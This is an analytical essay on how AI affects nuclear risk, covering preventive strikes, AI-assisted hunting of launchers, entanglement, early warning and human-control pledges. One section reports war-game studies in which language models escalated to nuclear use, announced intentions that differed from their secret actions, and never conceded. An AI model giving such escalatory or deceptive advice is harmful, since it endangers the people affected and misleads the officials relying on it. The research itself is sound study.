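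A preventive attack aims to stop a state from gaining a capability it doesn't yet have, so the danger begins before a new arsenal exists. Until the first bomb is ready, a rival can attack without risking nuclear retaliation, and it may see the approaching deadline as a reason to act. Waiting could also put the rival at a disadvantage in later crises. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found that nuclear-armed states prevail more often in crises with states that lack the weapons.

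Statistical studies also link nuclear weapons programs to conflict. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison 2012) found that the path to nuclear weapons is often violent, because rivals expect to lose an advantage soon. Beardsley and Asal's study of nuclear weapons as shields found that states with weapons programs were more prone to crises. Dangerous relations may cause both the programs and the crises, so neither result proves that the programs cause conflict.

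| Target | Attack | Program at the time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq | Israel, June 1981 | Reactor not yet operating | Reactor destroyed, but a larger secret program followed |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | Israel, September 2007 | Secret reactor nearly complete | No retaliation and no known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran | Israel and the United States, June 2025 | Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Badly damaged plants, less access for inspectors |
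| Iran | Renewed strikes, 2026 | Plants already damaged, uranium unaccounted for | No sign of rebuilding by October, and no field inspections for months |

Opinions differ most on Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Supporters say that it kept Saddam Hussein from getting a reactor and, eventually, plutonium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that the attack led Iraq to begin a determined secret weapons program. Iraq was getting close to a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the work. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, but the attack did not end his interest in the bomb.

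Israel's attack on Syria's al-Kibar reactor was much more successful. Syria had built the reactor with North Korean help and had little ability to replace it alone. A program that depends on one reactor and foreign help is an easier target than one with many sites and thousands of trained staff. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018, which allowed President Assad to deny that he had lost a reactor and to avoid retaliating. The civil war that began in 2011 then made a new program even less likely.

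Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. US intelligence had judged that spring that Iran was not building a weapon. The Pentagon later estimated that the attacks had set the program back by up to two years.

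The attackers bombed Iran again within a year, which suggests they did not think the first round had solved the problem. As far as outsiders know, Iran had no nuclear weapon by early December 2026. It would find enriching uranium much harder than before the attacks. But the attacks have also caused inspectors to lose track of material that could be enough for several bombs, and have given Iranians who want a deterrent a stronger argument.

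That loss of knowledge could make another attack more dangerous. In 2025, Israel and the United States could bomb Iran without expecting nuclear retaliation. If Iran secretly finished one or two weapons, an attacker might believe it was preventing Iran from getting a bomb when Iran already had one. With so few weapons, Iran would have a strong reason to use them early, before an attack destroyed them.

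A state can also protect its nuclear program by threatening conventional retaliation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The United States negotiated instead, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

If AI helped a state that already had fissile material build a bomb faster, its rivals would have less time to respond after learning that it had decided to build one. Some might miss the chance to attack before the bomb was finished. Others might attack as soon as a state had enough enriched uranium or plutonium, without waiting for evidence that it had decided to build a bomb. They might therefore attack a state that only wanted to keep that option open.

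## AI-assisted targeting and the survival of nuclear forces

Once a state has nuclear weapons, an enemy can escape retaliation only by destroying them, cutting them off from the leaders who would order their use, or shooting down the missiles that survive. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate is called a disarming strike, and nobody has ever attempted one against a nuclear-armed state. Premise 5 depends partly on whether AI could make such a strike feasible and partly on whether governments come to fear that it has. AI could also add to the danger if it speeds up conventional bombing and some of that bombing hits nuclear forces by mistake.

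### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to find a possible target, identify it, track it until a weapon arrives, strike it, and check whether the strike worked. A missile silo never moves, so the attacker mainly needs an accurate weapon. Submarines and mobile launchers (large trucks that carry missiles) are much easier to destroy than silos but much harder to find and track.

AI helps most with searching. An executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Image-recognition software can search such images for vehicles that look like missile launchers. Other programs combine the images with radar data and intercepted signals, a process called sensor fusion. Even if the software can't locate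 a launcher exactly, it may shrink the area an attacker has to search or bomb.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. AI might pick out a faint engine sound from ocean noise, or combine it with the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight wake that radar satellites can sometimes detect.

AI helps less with the later stages of targeting. It can match a weapon to a target more quickly, but it can't do much to shorten the weapon's flight time. It can compare pictures from before and after a strike, but the pictures don't show what is behind a collapsed tunnel entrance.

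A weakness at one stage limits the whole attack. Suppose an attacker finds half of an enemy's launchers and has a 90 percent chance of success at each of the next three stages, which are identifying, tracking and striking them. It would destroy about 36 percent of the launchers. If AI helped the attacker find 99 percent of them, it would destroy about 72 percent. Even if the enemy had only ten launchers, the chance of destroying them all would be about 4 percent.

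### The claim that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable

States protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them and having plenty of them. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology is making hardening and hiding less effective. Arms cuts since the Cold War have also left an attacker with fewer targets to destroy.

Lieber and Press have more precise evidence on hardening. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of their article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate as many as 200 silos.

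Destroying all 200 silos would take a lot of warheads. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo and failures are independent, one warhead per silo leaves an average of 20 silos intact. With two per silo, the average falls to two, but the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent. With three per silo, that chance rises to 82 percent. The country under attack might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

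Lieber and Press make a weaker claim about hiding. They argue that states can no longer count on concealment, but not that mobile missiles have become easy to find. They point out that the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors and can process the data much faster. They expect the strongest powers to keep their forces secure and weaker states with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

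### Pimpale's case that a large AI lead could end mutual deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that even a great power could lose its second-strike capability. He says an attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, and silo, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks the main obstacle to meeting these requirements has been cost, not physics.

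Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices. He adds that very accurate, low-yield weapons might cut the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, a number some governments might accept.

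Pimpale's argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the competition. He imagines the interceptor's price falling to $100,000, which would reverse the result. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but he predicts only a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the side building missiles could still add cheap decoys.

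Even a tenfold reduction looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. Research, development and administration make up between about half and two thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI made all of that work free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Pimpale expects some savings there, because engineering and testing account for most of the price of many parts. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its materials may cost only a few thousand. His reasoning applies better to specialized instruments made in small numbers than to welding and fuel.

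### Deception, countermeasures and near-perfect success

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, they argue that an attacker would have to hit nearly every silo, launcher and submarine at almost the same moment, without having rehearsed on the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president who attacked on that basis would risk retaliation against American cities while relying on a system that nobody could fully test.

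The defender can also respond, often cheaply, by building decoy launchers, hanging netting over roads, moving at night or under cloud, and driving faster. Navies can play recordings of submarines to confuse an enemy's microphones. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald modeled how an attacker might combine several kinds of sensor and found that simple changes in how a state operates its mobile missiles could easily keep them survivable today. He expects technical countermeasures to protect them into the near future as well. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, also found that low-cost countermeasures could defeat tracking by radar satellites.

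Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, whom Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite, adds that AI can also help the side that is hiding, for example by planning deceptions such as decoys that move like real launchers. Geist also argues that some of the attacker's problems may be too complex for any computer to solve, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. The argument about deception is more persuasive, because even a very capable program can't recover a signal that the sensors never received, and it may give a wrong answer with high confidence if an enemy has fed it false signals.

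Countermeasures take time, however, and a state may not know that it needs them. It can see a rival's new satellites and interceptors, but not better software for analyzing existing data. Winter-Levy therefore accepts that very fast progress in AI could open temporary "windows of vulnerability."

According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during some periods of the Cold War, without the help of AI. Winter-Levy replies that this never came close to making a disarming strike possible, since the Soviet Union had other forces. A state can therefore lose the protection of one kind of force without being disarmed, but a state with only one kind is more vulnerable.

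Some attackers would accept destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear force. The United States has long followed a policy called damage limitation, which means trying to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer hit its own cities. Supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Critics reply that no political aim could justify losing even two, so the capability adds fear without being usable. Better AI can't settle this dispute, because it is about what losses leaders would accept.

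On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the stronger case about Russia, China and the United States. The disarming strike Pimpale describes would require several huge projects to succeed together while the rival failed to adapt. Lieber and Press's warning is more convincing for the smallest arsenals.

### Why small arsenals are the most exposed

As calculated in the previous section, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each weapon has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten in a small arsenal. Against 100 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is only 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. The table gives this probability for other cases.

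| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 50 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An attacker who wanted a 95 percent chance of destroying every launcher would need a 99.5 percent chance of destroying each one if there were ten, and a 99.95 percent chance if there were 100. Better tracking would therefore endanger new nuclear states with a handful of launchers first.

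A nuclear force's ability to survive an attack depends on how many separate targets the attacker must destroy, which can be much smaller than the number of warheads. The United Kingdom has 225 usable warheads, but it carries all of its nuclear missiles on four submarines and normally keeps only one on patrol. An enemy that could reliably find that submarine and catch the others in port could disarm the country.

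The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. The attacker would use the same sensors and software to find every launcher, so if they work on one they will probably work on most. Suppose a new tracking system has a 90 percent chance of working as intended and a 10 percent chance of being deceived by the defender. The attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher if the system works, and a 51 percent chance if it is deceived. On average, each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that all 100 launchers are destroyed rises from 0.6 percent under independence to 81 percent.

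A large arsenal thus protects much less against one breakthrough than it appears to in the table. Having several types of launcher protects better than having many launchers, because a method that finds trucks may be useless against submarines. The attacker also faces a new danger, because if the defender has deceived the system, about 49 of the 100 launchers survive, and the attacker may not learn this until those launchers fire.

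### The hunt for mobile missiles in Iraq and Iran

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew many missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. A US Air Force survey later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used much better technology, the Maven Smart System. This software, made by Palantir, combines data from many sensors, marks possible targets and suggests which unit should strike them. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have struck before. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

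Iran's mobile launchers nevertheless proved hard to eliminate. By early April, after about five weeks of bombing, American intelligence estimated that half were intact, while Israel thought only 20 to 25 percent were operational. Israel Hayom (2026) explains that the American figure included launchers trapped in bombed tunnels and the Israeli figure did not. A CNN report carried by KQ2 says that Iran had made its launchers difficult to track by moving them after firing.

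A month later, the American estimate had risen. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes secret assessments that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites. The White House called anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military "delusional." The United States had too few bunker-busting bombs to spare, so it sealed many tunnel entrances without destroying what was inside, which partly explains the higher estimate. Iran may have dug out launchers that the earlier estimate had counted as lost, or that estimate may have been wrong. Either would show how hard it is to assess what a strike destroyed.

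These results favor the skeptics of a disarming strike. Two of the world's most advanced air forces controlled much of the sky and had weeks to search, yet a substantial share of the launchers remained usable. A disarming strike would have to succeed within hours. An attacker facing Russia or China would also encounter far stronger air defenses and have much more territory to search.

But the war was not a direct test, because the attackers used only conventional weapons. A nuclear attacker could destroy launchers across a wide area without knowing exactly where they were. The Israeli counting method is also more relevant to a disarming strike, since a launcher stuck in a tunnel for a week can't retaliate that week. Even so, a fifth or a quarter of a nuclear arsenal could do terrible damage.

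### When fear of exposure is enough

A state's belief that an enemy can find its missiles adds equally to the reciprocal fear of attack whether or not the belief is correct. Acton notes that a state worried that its forces might not survive a crisis might threaten to use them, or even use a few first. Dispersal, delegated authority and launch on warning all make an arsenal harder to destroy, but they also raise the risk of accidents or mistaken launches. For example, launchers that drive faster to escape tracking are more likely to crash.

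A state may also use its radios less to avoid revealing where its launchers are, but this makes it harder for its leaders to correct a mistake. Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree about whether AI could make a disarming strike work, but both expect fear of such a strike to produce changes like these. Pimpale thinks these changes could begin before anyone has built the systems he describes. The Institute for Law & AI also expects states to take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate if very advanced AI threatens it.

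It is hard to say how much of this fear would come from AI. Russia and China already worried about American missile defenses and, according to Acton, about long-range conventional weapons. AI-assisted tracking gives them another reason for the same worry. The American government can't easily reassure them, because it can't show that it doesn't have such software.

States can also respond more safely, with decoys, quieter submarines and better-protected communications, which make retaliation more certain without loosening control over the weapons. These options are open to a rich state with time to prepare, but a new nuclear state that discovers during a crisis that its ten launchers may be visible can do little except move them, delegate launch authority or fire.

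### Entanglement

Conventional attacks can threaten nuclear forces even when the attacker does not intend it. A Carnegie Endowment study calls the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement". Some missiles can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional units may share bases and support, and non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear weapons or the systems that command them.

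Acton points out that China's nuclear-armed DF-21A, for example, looks much like the DF-21D, a conventional anti-ship missile. American forces hunting the DF-21D to protect their carriers might destroy a DF-21A by mistake. Some Chinese strategists already suspect that the United States would destroy their nuclear missiles one at a time and call each loss an accident. The longer-range DF-26 is even harder to identify as nuclear or conventional, because it can carry either kind of warhead. Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that destroying nuclear-armed DF-26s that American officers thought were conventional would be "extremely escalatory" from China's point of view.

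AI might reduce such mistakes by detecting small differences between missiles that a tired analyst would miss. When the casings are identical, it can't identify the warhead inside without other evidence, such as the guards or vehicles nearby.

Nuclear and conventional forces also share some command and warning systems, and Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten these shared satellites and communications. For example, American early-warning satellites detect nuclear attacks and also help missile defenses stop conventional missiles. If China attacked the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, Washington might think that China was about to use nuclear weapons and wanted to hide the launch, a mistake Acton calls "misinterpreted warning." This could happen even if neither side feared for its own second-strike capability.

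### AI that is good at conventional war

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior American arms control official, thinks AI is more dangerous in targeting than inside nuclear command itself. He says that leaders at war with another nuclear power want to win the conventional fight but also have to keep it from turning nuclear. Striking a target that is valuable for the first aim can be disastrous for the second.

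Suppose a military asks an AI system for the quickest way to stop an enemy's air force from coordinating. The system recommends destroying a communications center, which is excellent advice in purely military terms. But the center also carries orders to nuclear missile units. The enemy's leaders lose contact with those units and conclude that a nuclear attack has begun, or that they must launch their missiles before they lose the ability to. This would be inadvertent escalation, because the attacker meant only to disrupt the air force.

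Human planners can make the same mistake, and sometimes they have knowingly accepted the danger. In the 1980s the US Navy prepared to attack Soviet missile submarines in their home waters if a major war broke out. Ford worries that AI will make such choices faster and in greater numbers than leaders can follow. He cites a report that a Maven operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, up from 30 without the system. At that rate, the operator has 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes, which leaves little time to consider what else a building might be used for.

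The scale of the Iran campaign suggests how often strikes on a nuclear power could hit command sites that also serve its nuclear forces. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so none of those sites served nuclear forces. If just 1 percent of the command sites hit in a campaign of that size against a nuclear power also served its nuclear forces, the attacker would hit about 20 such sites.

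An AI authorized to act alone could create a similar risk in space. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a military allowing such a system to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the enemy may see the attack as a strategic threat, even though neither side has connected AI to its nuclear command.

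No AI-recommended strike is known to have caused a nuclear scare. In the recent cases of entanglement, people apparently chose the targets. SIPRI (2026) discusses Ukraine's Spider Web operation of June 2025, in which drones attacked long-range bombers at Russian air bases, alongside the India-Pakistan conflict a month earlier. Russia was using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and neither did Pakistan after India's strike on Nur Khan.

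Militaries could instruct targeting software to reject any site with a known nuclear role, or to refer it to a senior commander. The software would probably apply that rule more consistently than hurried officers would. But the rule depends on accurate records, which militaries don't always have. On 28 February, during the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, intelligence maps still didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials thought human error was the more likely cause. Records of an enemy's nuclear command posts would probably be less accurate, because nuclear-armed states go to great lengths to hide those posts.

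## AI in early warning and crisis advice

In nuclear decisions, AI could use satellite and radar data to judge whether an attack has begun, advise leaders on how to respond, or launch weapons without a human order. Most government promises to limit these uses concern launching, which leaders were least likely to hand over to AI. A mistake in judging the data or advising leaders could still lead a human to order a nuclear strike.

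### How far AI has gone

As far as outsiders know, no state lets AI launch nuclear weapons. The closest precedent is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Ford writes that it would fire the remaining arsenal by itself, while *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official. In both accounts, it needed signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the leadership, so a false report of missiles in flight would not have been enough. Ford believes Russia still has it in service.

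AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives several reasons to think governments won't go further and let AI make launch decisions. Political leaders don't give away their most important decisions, an enemy could feed a launch system false data, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests might not reveal a secret project, but the argument about political leaders is convincing when applied to most governments. The most likely exception is a government that expects to be killed in a first strike, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for that reason.

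Outsiders know much less about how states use AI for early warning and crisis advice. Lin wrote in 2025 that no state's specific uses of AI in nuclear command were public. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The only progress they named was in protecting nuclear command networks from hackers.

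The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account, concluding from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems meant to predict launches. Both accounts could be accurate if the Pentagon classes such systems as intelligence rather than nuclear command. Predictions are also harder to check than warnings of a missile in flight, which radar can confirm. No sensor can confirm a launch that hasn't happened yet, and a leader who believes the prediction may decide to attack first.

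### What governments have promised

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

Nuclear-armed states' promises of human control differ in scope. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, and France has endorsed similar wording. Those actions could include warning and advice. Britain promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons. China's November 2024 statement with the United States covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle India put to the United Nations in October 2026 also covers only that decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop"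 AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*.

Lin shows that such a promise may require very little. He imagines a fully automated chain that collects the sensor data, determines that an attack is under way and gives the leader a confident recommendation. The leader still makes the decision, but has only the information the machine supplied. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) similarly argues that existing initiatives don't adequately address the risk of escalation from AI advice.

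Other governments can't check whether a state is keeping its promise, either. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but Lin points out that even an inspector standing beside a computer can't tell what it does without seeing the code it is running. States have also avoided firmer commitments. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, published by the Russian news site Pravda.Ru.

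### The 1983 alarm with AI in the bunker

Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 because it showed only five missiles, the satellites were new and the radars had detected nothing. An AI system's report in his place would have depended on its training. Its developers would have had no data from a real attack, so they would have trained it on data from test launches, exercises and routine monitoring.

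A system trained to recognize the heat of a rocket would probably have confirmed the alarm, because the existing software had already misclassified sunlight on clouds as a launch. A system trained on exercises that always began with hundreds of missiles might have classified the alarm as false, as Petrov did. But it might also have misclassified a real attack that began with one missile, like the one Russian officers feared in 1995.

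Depp and Scharre (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov used. This is less true of current language models, which could probably list his reasons for doubting the alarm if someone described it. But their training data includes accounts of Petrov, so a good answer would be weak evidence of how they would handle a kind of false alarm that nobody has written about.

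A system that combined data from several sources could have helped in 1983. It might have calculated the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile field, and warned that a reflection was possible. It could also have calculated for Petrov when radars would detect the missiles if they were real, but it could not have made the radar evidence available sooner. The Soviet Union later added a satellite with a different viewing angle, which supplied information that no software could have extracted from the original one.

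Even an excellent warning system would share the nuclear classifier's problem with rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, and that the system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm one night in 1,000. In 100,000 nights it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. If an independent radar that is right 99 percent of the time also reported an attack, the chance that the attack was real would still be only about 50 percent.

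Suppose that AI reduces false alarms to one night in 100,000, or about one every 270 years. If real attacks were equally rare, half of the system's alarms would still be false. But few officers would ever see a false alarm, so they would find it hard to doubt the system. Automation bias could therefore get worse as the system improved. Petrov distrusted the satellites partly because they were new, and a long record of accuracy would have removed that reason.

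The bias could also come from fear of blame, since an officer who overrules a correct warning may be responsible for a national disaster, and time pressure adds to the bias. Ford cites press reports that Israeli officers treated the output of the Lavender targeting program "as if it were a human decision," and that users of the American Maven system approved its suggestions in rapid succession. He says he can't judge whether the reports are fair. People who approve dozens of targets an hour may also behave differently from an officer facing the only alarm of his career.

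Automation bias can also favor restraint. If the system had labeled the signal as probably sunlight, Petrov could have accepted the label without thinking and been right. The danger comes from errors that neither the developers nor the officer expected. A partial remedy is to show officers the raw sensor data separately from the system's assessment, much as Strategic Air Command did after the false alarms of 1980.

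Lin's second historical test is the simulated attack that appeared on American displays in November 1979. He thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic simulation contains everything a real attack would. But an AI connected directly to the satellites and radars could have noticed that these sensors showed no launches, as the officers did, and probably faster. Lin's conclusion holds only if the AI received its data downstream of where the simulation entered the system.

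Warnings of cyberattacks may be harder to assess than warnings of missiles because radar cannot confirm them. Ford expects states to use AI both to attack nuclear command networks and to detect such attacks. A false alarm could convince a government that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that the US and China allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggests a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control."

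### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on AI advice. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a scale of 30 actions, from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed the action further up the scale.

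Press accounts often quote a figure of 95 percent but disagree about what it measures. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives it first as the share of games with nuclear strikes and then as the share with "nuclear signalling." Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 95 percent of games (20 of the 21), and that 95 percent of games also included what he classifies as tactical nuclear use.

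The second figure may be too high because Payne counts every action from "limited nuclear use" upward, including two that are only threats to destroy cities or to launch a final strike. Three times, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident made its chosen action more extreme.

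The rules also favored escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models received the results of each turn but not the point values. One scenario included a statement that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. No humans played the game, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

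Two results are still worrying. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing, whereas Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. GPT-5.2 also crossed the tactical threshold in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of its open-ended games. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. But a missile warning also imposes a deadline, and a model that seems restrained in open-ended tests may not stay restrained after a warning.

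Jensen and colleagues tested many more situations in less depth. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and gave each one to eight models, varying which country had to decide. In the escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. ERNIE, a Chinese model, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers. GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23 percent. Every model chose nuclear use itself in less than 2 percent of its answers. When asked whether a state without nuclear weapons should pursue them, every model advised against it at least 99 percent of the time.

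The gap between 2 percent and 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of resulting in nuclear use, nearly half the games would include nuclear use. Payne's counts imply that the models chose an action at or above his tactical threshold in only about 4 to 11 percent of their choices. So a model that seldom recommends nuclear use may still do so if a government consults it throughout a long crisis.

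The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by up to 8 percentage points, though for most models the change was not statistically significant.

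The wording of instructions can make a model more or less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral to play eight countries over 14 simulated days, and scored each action for how much it escalated the conflict. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think privately about de-escalation reduced the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making the model's word choices less random reduced it by 48 percent. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions, compared with about six across the ten runs without it.

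One small model and ten runs of each version are too little evidence for Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well. It does show that a user can change the advice substantially with a short instruction. A hurried staff officer could make the advice more escalatory in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

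None of the three studies compares the models with people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but that exercise had no nuclear options. In a real crisis, a leader could question or ignore the model or ask for more intelligence, and would also hear from human advisers. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which options a model might suggest to a leader than of what the leader would do. Newer versions have also since replaced the models tested.

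### Automated nuclear threats

A government might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear war against anyone who helped the Estonians, NATO leaders might doubt that Russia would risk its own destruction. They would doubt it less if a machine would carry out the threat even if Russia's leaders changed their minds.

Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to British members of parliament and the general public in a survey experiment. Respondents found the Russian threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when they read that Russia had automated it. The survey is good evidence that an automated threat can influence people, including some who might advise a prime minister, but weak evidence of how much it would influence a government. Respondents could not consult allies or check intelligence, and their answers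 had no consequences.

Such a threat would also be hard to make convincingly. The target would have to believe that the system existed and worked, and that nobody could switch it off. A government could claim this while keeping a hidden off switch, and its rivals couldn't inspect the code. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so Perimeter could hardly have frightened NATO. The survey is therefore better evidence that governments might be tempted to automate than that the threat would work. But even if the threat failed, the automated system could still launch by mistake.

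### The case for AI assistance

Ford argues that AI should be compared with what a president has now, which is a few minutes and a limited set of prepared strikes. AI might let the president ask for a plan that spared certain targets and see an estimate of the civilian deaths. He thinks this could leave more room for moral judgment. AI would help most in this way after a real attack. In a false alarm, a wider choice of strikes is useful only if its advice also makes it easier to wait.

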